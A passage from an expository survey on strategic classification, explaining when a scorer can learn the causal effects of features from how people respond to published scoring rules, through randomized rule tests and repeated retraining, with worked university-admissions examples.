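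Sellers face a similar problem when they set prices. Suppose a shop believes that it will sell 10 − p items at price p. It therefore charges 5 and expects to sell five items. If it would actually sell 15 − 2p items, it still sells five at that price, so it never discovers that charging 3.75 would bring in more money. *Structured Dynamic Pricing* (2023) discusses such "uninformative prices", where all the candidate demand curves meet, and notes that they cause trouble when they are also the best prices under one of those curves. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) describes an online retailer that stops learning about clicks once it stops bidding for advertisements. The retailer can start learning again with a single positive bid, but the university has to choose its change more carefully, since moving its weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.6) would still move both features equally.

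### When people change only one feature

With linear costs, each person puts the whole budget into one feature. Suppose the university records a third feature, the number of books at home, and that on suitable scales grades, cars and books were equal for every applicant before the rule. Only grades are causal, so β = (1, 0, 0). If each feature costs the same to change, the rule (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) leads everyone to work on their grades. Applicants have different budgets, so some raise their grades by one step and others by two or three.

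Bechavod and colleagues analyse this situation in a noiseless example. If an applicant started at x on all three features and raised grades by Δ, then the coefficients (b₁, b₂, b₃) make an error of

(b₁ + b₂ + b₃ − 1)·x + (b₁ − 1)·Δ.

Since x and Δ vary from person to person, the error is zero for everyone only if b₁ = 1 and b₂ + b₃ = 0. The university has learned the exact effect of grades and that the effects of cars and books sum to zero, but it can't tell (1, 0, 0) from (1, 5, −5).

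The university learns the effect of grades because the other two features still show what the grades used to be. Among applicants with the same car, those with better grades worked harder, and the university can see whether they did better later. It needs no baseline outcomes because it is comparing applicants who faced the same rule in the same year. But grades must rise by different amounts for different applicants. If everyone had the same budget and costs, grades would rise equally and the constant would absorb the effect as before.

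Prior knowledge could determine b₂ and b₃. If the university assumes that owning a better car or more books never makes a student do worse, then neither can be negative, and since they add up to zero, both must be zero. The data alone do not support this assumption, and it would be wrong for a feature that does harm, but it seems fairly safe for cars and books.

Now suppose instead that the rule puts most of its weight on books, and families respond by buying different numbers of them. The coefficients then make an error of

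(b₁ + b₂ + b₃ − 1)·x + b₃·Δ,

which is zero for everyone only if b₃ = 0 and b₁ + b₂ = 1. The university finds out that books do nothing, but the tie between grades and cars remains. This is the kind of case that Bechavod and colleagues have in mind when they claim that a fixed score is not enough. In their introduction, they say that if people facing such a score invest in a non-meaningful feature, an observer cannot tell whether the other features are meaningful.

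With only two tied features, the claim is false in their own model. Suppose the university records only grades and cars, and families improve their cars by varying amounts. The same calculation gives b₂ = 0 and b₁ + b₂ = 1, so b₁ = 1. The university learns that grades matter even though no one studied harder, because once it rules out cars, only grades can explain the relation in the old data.

Their main theorem about recovery covers only the features that people have modified, and they say the learner cannot judge a feature that nobody modifies. But the proof bounds the error for every combination of features that varied either originally or because of the response. If two features always rise together, they originally vary in only one direction. When people change one of them by differing amounts, this adds the second direction, and the bound then applies to both coefficients. Three features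 that rise together also start with one direction, so changing only one of them gives two directions and leaves one combination without a bound.

The argument from elimination works only if there is no hidden common cause. Suppose that grades and cars both reflect family support, which the university does not record and which raises success directly. Gaming the car still shows that the car has no effect, provided that the amount of gaming is unrelated to anything else that affects success. But the old relation between grades and success may be partly or entirely due to family support. To learn directly whether grades affect success, the university needs some applicants to change their grades.

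When outcomes are noisy, the university also needs enough people to change a feature by a large enough amount. For a single fixed rule, Bechavod and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of applicants. The bound also includes a constant that depends on the share of people with a given set of costs, multiplied by the square of how far they can move the feature. The bound is therefore looser when few people change the feature or their changes are small.

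### When people face different costs

The same rule can lead different people to change different features. Suppose again that β = (1, 0), that grades and cars start out equal, and that the university publishes the rule (0.5, 0.5). Costs are linear and everyone has a budget of 1. For half the applicants, the students, a step in grades costs 1 and a step in cars costs 2. For the other half, the renters, these costs are reversed. Each group changes the feature that costs it less.

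| Group | Costs (grades, car) | New features | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | (1, 2) | (x + 1, x) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Renters | (2, 1) | (x, x + 1) | 0.5 | 0 |

The average predicted gain equals the average actual gain, so a university that checked only averages would still think its rule was accurate. But the rule now underestimates every student and overestimates every renter. The university can notice this without knowing anyone's costs, because the students are the applicants who score higher on grades than on cars. To fit both groups, the coefficients must satisfy b₁ + b₂ = 1 and b₁ − b₂ = 1, which gives (1, 0). A refit would find these coefficients even if the constant were unknown.

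The university would not need many applicants either. About 125 are enough for a standard error of 0.1 on each coefficient if the original features and the noise both have variance 1 and applicants of both types start from the same distribution. That is close to the number needed when features are uncorrelated. If only one applicant in a hundred were a student, the university would need about 2,550.

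So the university can learn from the same rule when people's costs differ, even though it learned nothing when everyone had the same quadratic costs. Bechavod and colleagues note that their results extend beyond linear costs as long as people do not change several features in a perfectly correlated way. When everyone has the same quadratic costs, people's changes are perfectly correlated in this way.

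Some differences between people are less useful than others. If people differ only in the gaming ability that Björkegren and colleagues describe, they move different distances but all in the direction Gw. With two tied features, this variation is enough to identify both coefficients under a rule such as (0.8, 0.2) when G is the identity, because more able people then gain more in grades than in cars. Under (0.5, 0.5) the variation doesn't help, since everyone's grades and cars remain equal however far they move. With three tied features, one combination of coefficients would always remain unidentified.

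It is also hard to measure these differences for individuals. In their Kenyan experiment, Björkegren and colleagues compared how much each participant changed in response to payments with how much their model predicted. They then shrank the estimated individual deviations to 0.5% of their size to reduce the influence of noise and outliers. A scorer probably shouldn't rely on knowing who is good at gaming. The method above doesn't require this knowledge, because it uses only the features people end up with.

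Frankel and Kartik treat differences in gaming ability as a problem because their scorer wants to know people's natural levels. In one of their numerical examples, natural level and gaming ability are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. When the rule gives the feature no weight, the slope for predicting natural level from the feature is 1. At the stable rule, the slope is about 0.68, since some people now have high values only because they are good at gaming. Frankel and Kartik show that the scorer can predict better by committing to a lower weight, about 0.59, which discourages gaming.

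A scorer looking for causes can use the same drop in the slope. If raising the feature had raised the outcome one for one, the slope would have stayed at 1. Its fall to 0.68 is evidence that the changes did not carry through to the outcome, provided the scorer knows what the slope was before the rule and gaming ability is unrelated to the natural level. Such a scorer might reasonably want more of this variation, at least for a while, even though it makes predictions less accurate.

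The results in this part hold only if the effort people need to change their features is unrelated to the other things that affect their outcomes. There is good reason to doubt this in university admissions. In a simulation by Harris and colleagues, disadvantaged applicants start with lower scores, need more effort to raise them, and have lower baseline grades at college.

Suppose that the students in the table come from more supportive families than the renters, and that this support directly raises success. If the support puts students ahead of renters by 1, true coefficients of (0.5, 0.5) would produce the same differences in outcomes as (1, 0) would without the support. If it puts them ahead by 2, the true coefficients could be (0, 1), so that only the cars would affect success. The university would see the same records in all three cases, apart from a constant added to every outcome.

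A hidden cause can also bias the estimates when it is unrelated to costs. Suppose family support raises both the original features and success, but is equally common among students and renters. Comparing the groups then gives the correct difference between the two coefficients, but least squares overestimates both by the same amount. The university would be right that grades matter more than cars, but it might also conclude that cars matter when they don't.

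Old records offer a partial check. Suppose that most of the students come from areas with good public libraries, and that the university recorded applicants' addresses before it published any rule. If applicants from those areas already did better than others with the same grades and cars, then whatever makes studying easier probably comes with other advantages. If they did no better, the comparison is more credible, though an unrecorded difference within areas could still distort it.

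The table below lists the cases in which the features were exactly tied before the rule and only grades are causal. It assumes no hidden common causes except where a row mentions them. "Baseline outcomes" are outcomes from comparable applicants before the rule.

| What the scorer assumes | What one fixed rule shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Grades and cars; same quadratic costs for all; no baseline outcomes | The coefficients add up to 1 | How to divide the 1 between grades and cars |
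| The same, with baseline outcomes, under a rule that moves both features equally | The coefficients add up to 1 | How to divide the 1 between grades and cars |
| The same, with baseline outcomes, under a rule that moves them unequally | Both coefficients | Nothing |
| Grades, cars and books; people change only grades, by varying amounts | Grades have a coefficient of 1; the other two add up to 0 | The separate coefficients of cars and books |
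| Grades, cars and books; people change only books, by varying amounts | Books have no effect; the other two add up to 1 | How to divide the 1 between grades and cars |
| Grades and cars; people change only cars, by varying amounts | Both coefficients | Nothing |
| The same, but a hidden cause lies behind the original features and is unrelated to the changes | Cars have no effect | The effect of grades |
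| Grades and cars; linear costs; some people change grades and others cars, for reasons unrelated to the outcome | Both coefficients | Nothing |
| The same, but costs are related to a hidden cause of the outcome | Neither coefficient reliably | Both coefficients |

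## Publishing different rules to test the features

A university that has learned what it can from one rule can publish another. Applicants then change different features, or change the same features by different amounts, and the university can see whether their success changes too.

Suppose it assigns each applicant at random to rule A or rule B and tells applicants which weights apply to them. Apart from chance differences, the two groups start with the same average features and the same average family wealth. When the university subtracts one group's average outcome from the other's, everything cancels except the effect of the responses:

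average y under A − average y under B = β·(Δ_A − Δ_B).

Δ_A and Δ_B are the average changes in features that the two rules cause. Their difference equals the difference between the two groups' average recorded features, so the university doesn't need to know how hard it is for each person to change their features. Hidden wealth doesn't bias this difference, because it is equally common in both groups and neither rule changes it.

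### How many rules it takes

Each comparison gives one equation, and β has one unknown per feature. If the university trusts only differences between group averages, it needs d equations to solve for d features, and therefore d + 1 rules, including a baseline. The d differences must also be linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others.

For example, let β = (1, 0), and let G have diagonal entries of 1 for grades and 4 for cars. The university tries three rules.

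| Rule (grades, car) | Change in grades | Change in cars | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Comparing the second row with the first gives b₁ = 1, and comparing the third with the first gives 4b₂ = 0. Without the baseline, the university would have only the difference between the last two rows, b₁ − 4b₂ = 1, which holds for both (b₁, b₂) = (1, 0) and (b₁, b₂) = (5, 1). Replacing the rule (0, 1) with (2, 0) would not help, because (2, 0) only moves grades twice as far as (1, 0) does.

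Publishing another rule helps only if people respond to it differently. With linear costs, two rules can produce the same response. In the earlier example, where a step cost 3 units for grades and 1 for cars, families facing weights of 0.6 on grades and 0.3 on cars spent everything on cars. If the weight on cars stayed at 0.3, they would do the same with a weight of 0.7 on grades, and the university would learn nothing new until that weight passed 0.9. With quadratic costs, independent weights produce independent shifts as long as G is invertible. If every action that moves one feature moves another in the same proportion, G is not invertible, and no set of rules can separate the two.

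Nearly identical rules also make estimates imprecise. Suppose factors other than grades and cars contribute a variance of 1 to success. With the rules in the table, 200 applicants per rule are enough to estimate the effect of grades with a standard error of 0.1. If the university instead compares (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4), it needs about 4,200 per rule, because the last two rules move the features in similar directions.

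The university needs fewer rules if it also trusts some of the variation in its old records. When grades and cars are exactly tied and have no hidden common cause, the university can already tell from those records that the two coefficients add up to 1, so one more equation determines both.

Researchers who control the variables directly can need fewer experiments. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) shows that, when there are no hidden variables, N − 1 experiments are enough to find out which of N variables cause which if each experiment randomizes a single variable. If researchers can randomize many variables at once, independently of each other, log₂(N) + 1 are enough. For eight variables, that means four experiments instead of seven. A published rule gives less control, because people with the same quadratic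 costs all move in the same direction. The university could get closer to independent randomization by giving each applicant slightly different weights, so that a single year contains many rules.

### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues explain why old records can't generally replace trying several rules to find one that helps students. They imagine a procedure that takes the joint distribution of the features and the outcome, along with how hard each possible change is to make, and returns a rule that raises the average outcome or reports that none exists. Their Theorem 4.1 proves that anyone who had this procedure and knew which pairs of variables were directly linked could work out the direction of every link, with one call to the procedure per link.

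The software company from earlier, which sees that its better engineers contribute more to open-source projects, illustrates the proof. The company uses the procedure to look for a rule that raises skill, specifying that people can change their contributions without effort but that any other change takes more effort than a score could justify. If contributing builds skill, some rule that rewards the right contributions will raise skill, and the procedure must return one. If skill leads to contributions instead, changing contributions can't affect skill, and the procedure must report failure. Either result reveals the direction of causation. The company can then repeat this for every other linked pair of variables, treating one as the outcome each time.

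The proof assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect. Given faithfulness, this holds in a broad class of models that add independent noise to each effect. It can fail when a cause changes only the spread of an outcome. The stake in a fair bet affects how much a gambler wins or loses but not the average winnings, so no rule about stakes can raise that average. The procedure would correctly report failure, but someone using the theorem would wrongly conclude that the stake has no effect on winnings.

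Miller and colleagues remark that their results "are not hardness results per se". The barrier they found is the familiar one that observational data often do not identify causes, not a new computational or statistical one. Their theorem also concerns a procedure that works for any costs and any choice of outcome. If a university finds one rule that raises success under its applicants' real costs, it has learned only that β·Gw is positive for that rule. A scorer with a single outcome and a single set of costs may find a good rule while many of the causal model's arrows remain unknown. For such a scorer, the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) goes too far in describing the design of good rules as equivalent to identifying the causal model.

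### Using the rule as an experiment

The imagined procedure has to work from an existing distribution. Shavit and colleagues reply that a scorer can also intervene by publishing a rule. People respond to whatever rule the scorer chooses, and the scorer can observe what happens to their outcomes.

Shavit and colleagues' method for raising outcomes takes d + 1 rounds for d features. The scorer first sets every weight to zero and records the average outcome as a baseline. In each later round, the scorer gives one feature a weight of 1 and the rest 0, then subtracts the baseline from the new average outcome to get the gain from rewarding that feature. With quadratic costs, the gain from any other rule is the sum of these gains, each multiplied by the rule's weight on that feature. Doubling every weight would therefore double the total gain, so Shavit and colleagues limit the overall size of the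 weights. Within that limit, the best rule has weights proportional to the gains.

The method uses only average outcomes. The scorer doesn't need to know how hard it is for people to change their features, or even how many relevant features are missing from the records. The rules don't depend on earlier results, so the scorer can publish them all at once to different groups.

But the gain from rewarding a feature is different from the effect of the feature itself. The two differ widely in the earlier car insurer example, because buying a car or learning to ride a motorcycle also changes how carefully people drive. The following effects are calculated from the numbers in that example and measured as accident costs avoided.

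| Feature | Effect of the feature itself | Effect of giving it a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | 0 | 2 |
| Driving a minivan | 0 | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | 1 | −1 |

The procedure measures the last column, which in matrix form is Gᵀβ. Based on these values, the insurer would reward car ownership and penalize licences in the ratio 2 to −1. This is the right rule for reducing accidents, but anyone who read its weights as causal coefficients would be wrong about both cars and licences.

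If the scorer records every feature that affects the outcome, it can also use the same rounds to estimate β. The changes in average features give G, the changes in average outcomes give Gᵀβ, and the scorer can solve for β if G is invertible. This is the same calculation as in the table of three rules. Statisticians usually combine such comparisons using two-stage least squares. The insurer can't estimate β this way because it does not record how defensively people drive. Its equations would give incorrect coefficients of 2 for car ownership and −1 for the licence. Assigning more customers to each rule would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

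### Estimating the coefficients in four steps

The least-squares method of Shavit and colleagues, which came up earlier, is for a scorer who sees every feature. In full, it has four steps:

1. Disclose no rule, and estimate the average features and how they vary together.
2. Reward one feature at a time, and use the average changes in features to estimate G.
3. Compute the rule that would make the data most informative, by maximizing the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix E[(x + Gw)(x + Gw)ᵀ].
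4. Publish that rule, collect features and outcomes, and run least squares.

The first three steps use no outcomes. This helps when features arrive within a year but outcomes take several, and it lets the scorer limit the expensive collection of outcome data to a single rule.

However, one final rule can add only one missing direction. Let m be the list of average features after people respond to that rule. The matrix in step 3 is then the covariance matrix plus mmᵀ, which can raise the rank by at most 1. If grades, cars and books are exactly tied, the covariance matrix has rank 1, so the final data have rank at most 2 and cannot identify three coefficients. The informal version of the theorem requires only that people's actions can move the features in every missing direction, which is not enough with a single final rule. The detailed algorithm also calculates its sample sizes by dividing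 by the smallest eigenvalue of the original matrix, which is zero when features are exactly tied. The guarantee therefore covers nearly tied features, for which the method makes estimates more precise, but not exactly tied ones.

Step 3 may also be harder than the paper suggests. It describes the most informative rule as unique and the task of finding it as a convex problem, which a computer can solve efficiently. But in the earlier example with tied grades and cars, the rules (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both give a smallest eigenvalue of 0.38, while the rule halfway between them, (0, 0), gives 0. A function with this shape can have several peaks, so a search can stop at the wrong one. With only a few features, the university could compare many candidate rules on a computer before publishing any.

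A simple fix for the exact tie is to record outcomes in the first two steps as well. Those steps already use d + 1 rules, so if the rules move the features independently, the university can estimate β from those outcomes and may not need the final rule. But it would have to wait for the outcomes, which removes much of the four-step method's speed advantage.

### When features cause one another

So far, the model has treated features as separate inputs to the outcome. But one feature may cause another, and some features may be effects of the outcome. Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, give the example of PhD admissions, where advanced mathematics courses improve research ability, and research ability leads to strong recommendation letters. They ask whether a scorer who doesn't initially know which way the causation runs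 can find out by publishing rules.

When the effort needed to change a feature grows roughly quadratically, so that small changes take almost no effort, it is enough to reward each feature separately. For n features, this takes n rules, plus data from people who face no rule. Suppose a department rewards courses, and students take more of them. If courses cause research ability, students with a given number of courses will have the same average ability as before. If the department rewards letters instead, some students will work directly on their letters, for example by lobbying their professors, so students with letters of a given strength will have lower average ability than before. This change indicates that letters are an effect of ability.

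The algorithm looks for a variable that comes before all its neighbours in the causal order. Rewarding such a variable doesn't change its statistical relation to any neighbour, after controlling for causes already found. The algorithm draws arrows from that variable to its neighbours, sets it aside, and repeats the search among the rest. If no feature passes the test, the outcome must come next.

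Yan and colleagues also show that rewarding an effect of the outcome can be worthwhile. Suppose each unit of coursework raises ability by one unit and each unit of ability raises the strength of a letter by three, but letters don't affect ability. Students have a quadratic effort budget that lets them raise ability by at most 1. If the department rewards only letters, students put three times as much effort into courses as into the letters themselves, and ability rises by about 0.95. If each unit of ability instead raises letter strength by only 0.1, most of the effort goes directly into letters and ability rises by about 0.1.

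Rewarding one feature at a time may fail under other cost functions. If taking courses is an easy way to improve letters, a reward for letters may lead everyone to take courses instead of working on the letter directly. For a wider class of cost functions that includes linear ones, Yan and colleagues therefore reward a feature only after subtracting the value predicted from its causes. Improving a cause raises the feature and its predicted value equally, which leaves the score unchanged, so people change only the feature itself. The scorer doesn't know the causes at the start and has to test guesses, which can take up to n(n − 1)/2 rules for n features. For ten features, that is 45 rules instead of 10.

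With linear effects and linear costs, the scorer may not need the graph. Each person changes one feature up or down, so with n features there are at most 2n responses. The scorer can look for new responses by publishing rules under which those already seen would earn nothing. For each response, the scorer then computes the most accurate rule that would induce it, and keeps the rules that offer the best combinations of accuracy and improvement. The theorem limits this search to 2n rules. The search works even when some features cannot change and the directions of their arrows remain unknown.

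These algorithms rely on the strong assumptions that there are no hidden common causes, that the scorer knows which variables are directly linked, that there are unlimited data under each rule, and that faithfulness holds. The people being scored must also know the causal graph that the scorer is trying to discover. Students may well know that courses help them earn better letters, but it is less clear that they know how much. For a university, the most serious restriction is ruling out hidden causes. Comparing average outcomes between random groups works even when family wealth is hidden, but the graph algorithms do not. A university that only wants β for a few separate features is therefore probably better off with the simpler comparison.

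### Testing several rules at once

Publishing rules one after another is slow when outcomes take years. If applicants need a year to respond and three more to finish a degree, each round takes four years. Testing ten features takes 11 rounds, or 44 years in sequence. If the university publishes all 11 rules at once, each to a different random group, it has the results in about four years. The groups also take the same courses and graduate into the same economy, so a change in either can't be mistaken for an effect of the rules. Shavit and colleagues recommend their own procedures mainly where the delay is fairly short, as in predicting short-term creditworthiness.

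Running rules in sequence causes another problem if the same people return. The model assumes new people in every round. A borrower who gained a qualification under one rule still has it under the next, so the lender would count some effects of the old rule as effects of the new one.

Each group must know its own weights and believe that they matter. *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents* (2020) argues that learning whom to treat requires new experimental designs when people respond to the targeting rule. Randomly admitting some of the university's applicants would show the effect of admission, but not how applicants respond to different weights.

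The Kenyan phone experiment by Björkegren and colleagues is a useful model for the groups. It randomly assigned weekly payments and included a control condition. Everyone received the same notification and had to opt in before seeing the details, so an unattractive payment could not affect who joined that week. Each cent of incentive for sending texts raised the number sent by about 24.5, while each cent for calling more people during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. Rewarding missed outgoing calls also seemed to raise the number of texts, by about 4.2, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.058).

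These are estimates of entries in G. Even with nearly 8,000 person-weeks of data, the estimates of how rewarding one behaviour affects another were so noisy that the researchers set these effects to zero in their cost estimates. A university would therefore probably need large groups to learn how a weight on cars affects grades. If it only wants β, it can use the observed differences in average features directly, without estimating all of G.

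Competition for places complicates parallel groups. Sahoo and Wager (2022), in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, study a college that admits a fixed share of its applicants, so its cut-off score depends on how everyone responds. Testing a new rule on a few hundred applicants may hardly move the cut-off, but applying it to everyone could raise the cut-off and change how people respond. Sahoo and Wager make small random changes to each person's weights and threshold, equally likely to go up or down, and estimate how these changes affect outcomes. They then adjust the general rule in the direction that improves outcomes. They tested the method in simulations, including one based on data from a national survey of American students that began in 1988. They aimed to find a better selection rule, not to estimate β, but such individual changes can also supply many independent shifts in a single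 year.

If a university sees outcomes only for students it admits, the admitted groups may differ in hidden advantages even if the applicant groups did not, because different rules admit different students. The university could instead admit students under its usual rule and use the test rules to award something else, such as a scholarship. Admitted students would have to learn about the award early enough to change their features before the university records them.

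### What the tests cost

While a test is running, some people receive scores that predict their success poorly. In the table of three rules, applicants under the rule (0, 1) improve their cars by four steps, and if their grades and cars were equal before, the score overestimates their success by four. The baseline rule (0, 0) gives everyone the same score, so it can't rank anyone. With 200 applicants per rule, the test would affect 600 people, a small share of applicants at a large university but perhaps all of them at a small college.

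The university can avoid the extreme rules by testing small changes to its current one. Shavit and colleagues note that their outcome procedure still works if the scorer adds the same list of weights to every test rule. From a current rule of (0.8, 0.2), the university could try (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.3). Scores would stay close to normal, but each response would be a tenth as large as in the original test, so the university would need about 20,000 applicants per rule instead of 200 for the same precision.

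*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, treats choosing which rules to test as a bandit problem. Each trial provides information but can add regret, which is the rule's prediction error minus that of the best rule, both measured after people have responded. The scorer can also use data collected under one rule to work out how other rules would have scored the same people. If small changes in the weights cause only small changes in behaviour, the scorer can use this to reject some rules without publishing them. This reduces the number of tests needed to find an accurate rule, but a rule that predicts badly may still be the one that distinguishes causal from non-causal features.

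*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) finds a related trade-off in prediction, where more aggressive interventions improve outcomes but make it harder to generalize from the resulting data. By contrast, larger responses make estimates of β more precise, provided the linear model still holds for changes of that size.

Learning the causes may still lead to less error and harm than searching for a good rule without them. Yan and colleagues compared their one-feature-at-a-time method with a general-purpose optimizer that tried rules without learning the graph. In simulations with linear effects and quadratic costs, run on 30 random chains of variables at each size, their method accumulated less prediction error and did less harm to outcomes along the way. This is encouraging, although real applicants are unlikely to fit the model as well as simulated ones.

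The test also harms people in the test group in ways that the prediction error doesn't measure. Families who face the rule (0, 1) spend money on cars for no educational benefit, and families who can't afford the cars fall behind. Random assignment gives everyone the same chance of facing this rule, but some families can satisfy it more easily than others.

Björkegren and colleagues had approval from ethics boards at three institutions. Participants volunteered and received 100 Kenyan shillings a week for uploading data, plus any rewards from the tests. A university could similarly ask for volunteers, guarantee that the test won't affect admission, and offer a modest scholarship under the test rule. If volunteers differ from other applicants only in how hard it is for them to change their features, the estimate of β still applies to everyone. A modest scholarship would probably change features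 only slightly, so the university would need more volunteers to measure the effects of those changes.

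## Learning from routine retraining

Most scorers will never assign people to odd rules just to run a test, but many refit their rules every year or two because the old weights no longer predict well. People respond to each new set of weights, so after a few refits the scorer has data from several rules without having planned it.

Bechavod and colleagues study a scorer who does only this. Their procedure has four steps:

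1. Publish a rule and keep it in force for a batch of n people.
2. Record each person's features after the response and, later, each person's outcome.
3. Fit least squares to all the records so far, from every batch.
4. Publish the fitted coefficients as the next rule, and repeat.

The scorer doesn't need to know anyone's original features or costs.

Suppose grades, cars and books start out equal for every applicant, and only grades are causal. Raising grades by one step uses three units of a family's budget, while raising cars or books by one step uses one unit. Budgets differ between families. The university's first scoring rule puts most of its weight on books. When several rules fit equally well, the university picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

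| Batch | Rule (grades, cars, books) | What families change | What all the records so far imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | Books | Books have no effect; grades and cars add up to 1 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Cars | Cars have no effect either, so grades have a coefficient of 1 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | Grades | The same |

The university finds the causal feature at its second refit, before any applicant has studied harder. Whenever families spend their budgets on a useless feature, the next refit removes its weight and the families move on to another.

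Keeping its old files stops the university from alternating forever between rewarding cars and rewarding books. If it refitted on the latest batch alone, the second batch would show that cars do nothing but would leave grades tied with books. The next rule would be (0.5, 0, 0.5), families would go back to buying books, and the refit after that would return to (0.5, 0.5, 0).

### What the procedure guarantees

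Theorem 4.1 of Bechavod and colleagues covers the features that people have changed in at least one batch. Call this set D, let t be the number of people seen so far, and let b be the latest estimate of β. Leaving out numerical constants, the theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

√( Σ (b_k − β_k)² ) ≤ √( d·t·log(d/δ) ) / (λ·n),

where the sum runs over the features k in D, and d is the total number of features. The batch size n also has to exceed a minimum that grows with √t. The original variation in the data may still settle the coefficient of a feature that nobody has changed, as it did for grades in the table.

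The proof compares two quantities. Let e = b − β be the error. Since b fits the records at least as well as β does,

Σ (e·x)² ≤ 2 Σ noise·(e·x),

where x now stands for the recorded features and both sums run over all t people. The left side is large if the features vary in the direction of the error. At least one batch of n people contains such variation, so the left side is at least about λ·n times the squared length of e. The right side adds up noise that mostly cancels, so it grows only like √t times the length of e. Dividing one by the other gives the bound.

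The constant λ measures how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least, among the directions that the data cover. With linear costs, each person changes only one feature. If a tenth of applicants move a feature by two steps, they contribute 0.1·2² = 0.4 to the variation in that feature. With other costs, people may change several features together, which makes λ smaller. For example, if two features are equal for everyone at the start and people change each by amounts with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the variation in the direction that separates the two features is only 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.9 the bound is ten times looser than at ρ = 0, and at ρ = 1 it gives no information about the difference between the two coefficients.

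Oddly, the guarantee gets weaker as records accumulate. With batches of 1,000 people, √(t/n) rises from about 0.03 after one batch to 0.3 after a hundred. The proof allows for the possibility that people changed a feature in only one batch, while all the other batches contributed noise. But adding records that fit the model can't increase the variance of a least-squares estimate, so the bound gets worse only because of how the proof counts noise.

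### A good feature that nobody tries

Retraining removed the weight on books and cars because people changed those features. Retraining is much worse at finding a useful feature that people have no reason to change.

Example 5.1 of Bechavod and colleagues has two features with β = (1, 2). For illustration, let the features be units of a writing course and units of a maths course. No applicant has taken either course before, so they all start at (0, 0). Both courses cost the same per unit, applicants have different budgets, and there is no noise.

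If the first rule puts more weight on writing, everyone takes writing, and each unit raises success by 1. Every pair of coefficients (1, b) then fits the records perfectly, because nobody takes maths. The fit with the smallest weights is (1, 0). The university publishes it, the next applicants also take writing, and the next refit gives (1, 0) again. All the predictions are exactly right, but applicants gain 1 from each unit of their budget when they could gain 2.

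Bechavod and colleagues get out of this by changing how the scorer chooses among equally good fits. The scorer looks for directions in which the recorded features have never varied, picks a vector v of length 1 that points in those directions, and publishes

smallest-weight fit + α·v.

Adding α·v doesn't change any prediction about past applicants, so the new rule fits the old records equally well. Here v = (0, 1), and the published rule is (1, α). If α is 0.8, everyone still takes writing and the university learns nothing. If α is 1.5, everyone switches to maths. Each unit of maths raises success by 2, though the rule predicted 1.5, so only the coefficients (1, 2) fit both the old and new records. The university publishes (1, 2), and applicants keep taking maths.

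The threshold of 1 holds only because the courses cost the same. If maths cost three times as much, α would have to exceed 3. The scorer doesn't know these costs, so the theorem about this procedure requires an α large enough to outweigh any difference in cost and any weight already on the explored features. With quadratic costs, even a small α would lead people to take a little maths, but such a small response would make the estimate imprecise.

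When α is large enough, people in each batch change at least one feature that the records have not yet separated from the rest. The data therefore gain at least one new direction per batch, and d batches are enough to cover them all. Theorem 5.2 says that if T people arrive in total and T is at least d·n, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error across all d coefficients is at most about

√( d·T·log(d/δ) ) / (λ·n).

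A larger n makes this smaller, so the best choice is the largest batch that still leaves room for d of them, which is about T/d. The error is then at most about

d·√( d·log(d/δ)/T ) / λ.

With ten features and 100,000 applicants, each batch would contain 10,000 people. Ignoring λ, the logarithm and other constants, the bound is 0.1. An ordinary regression with ten uncorrelated features of variance 1 would have a total error of about 0.01. The true error from exploring in sequence is probably between these two figures. If each batch moves exactly one feature and nothing else varies, each coefficient is estimated from only a tenth of the applicants, and the total error is about 0.03.

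Large batches are also slow. At four years per batch, ten batches take 40 years. To choose n, the university must know roughly how many applicants it will score over that whole period.

### Is this still routine retraining?

Shavit and colleagues mention the tie-breaking rule only in parentheses when they summarize the result. But in the example with two courses, retraining without the rule never finds the second coefficient.

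I'd call the procedure deliberate exploration, because it puts a weight of α on an untried feature to make people do something that the scorer has not yet seen. When several rules fit the old records equally well, ordinary software drops a column or prefers small weights, and both methods tend to put no weight on an untried feature. There is still a case for calling the procedure natural, because any scorer has to break such ties somehow, and this one always publishes a rule that fits the old records as well as any other. The procedure resembles the planned test rules of the previous section, except that the scorer chooses each rule after seeing earlier results and applies it to everybody.

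The resulting rules can also be hard to defend. After the first batch in the table, the university can't separate the effect of grades from that of cars, so v is proportional to (1, −1, 0) or its opposite. With α = 5, the university might publish a rule of about (4, −3, 0). Families would respond by arriving in worse cars, because a step in cars is much easier than a step in grades. The university would learn that cars have no effect, but it would first have to justify penalizing good cars to a year's worth of applicants.

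Sometimes noise in the data leads a scorer to explore by accident. If grades and cars have a correlation of 0.999, the best fit is unique and the tie-breaking rule never applies. But with 100 applicants and noise of variance 1, each coefficient has a standard error of about 2.2. The first fitted rule could easily be (3, −2) or (−1, 2), and people would respond strongly to either. Their responses would supply much of the variation that the original records lacked. Many scorers penalize large weights to keep predictions steady, which mostly prevents this.

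### When the rule stops moving

The rule (1, 0) for the two courses is performatively stable, because refitting to the data it produces gives the scorer no reason to change it. In the linear model without hidden causes, the true coefficients β are always stable, because they predict as well as possible however people respond. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of research on such feedback, lists using only causal features as one way to reach stability without retraining, assuming that publishing the model changes the features but not the outcome. In the linear model, the weaker assumption that the rule affects the outcome only through the features is enough. But a stable rule need not match β. The rule (1, 0) doesn't, and neither does the rule (0.5, 0.5) for tied grades and cars, which is stable if every applicant changes both features equally.

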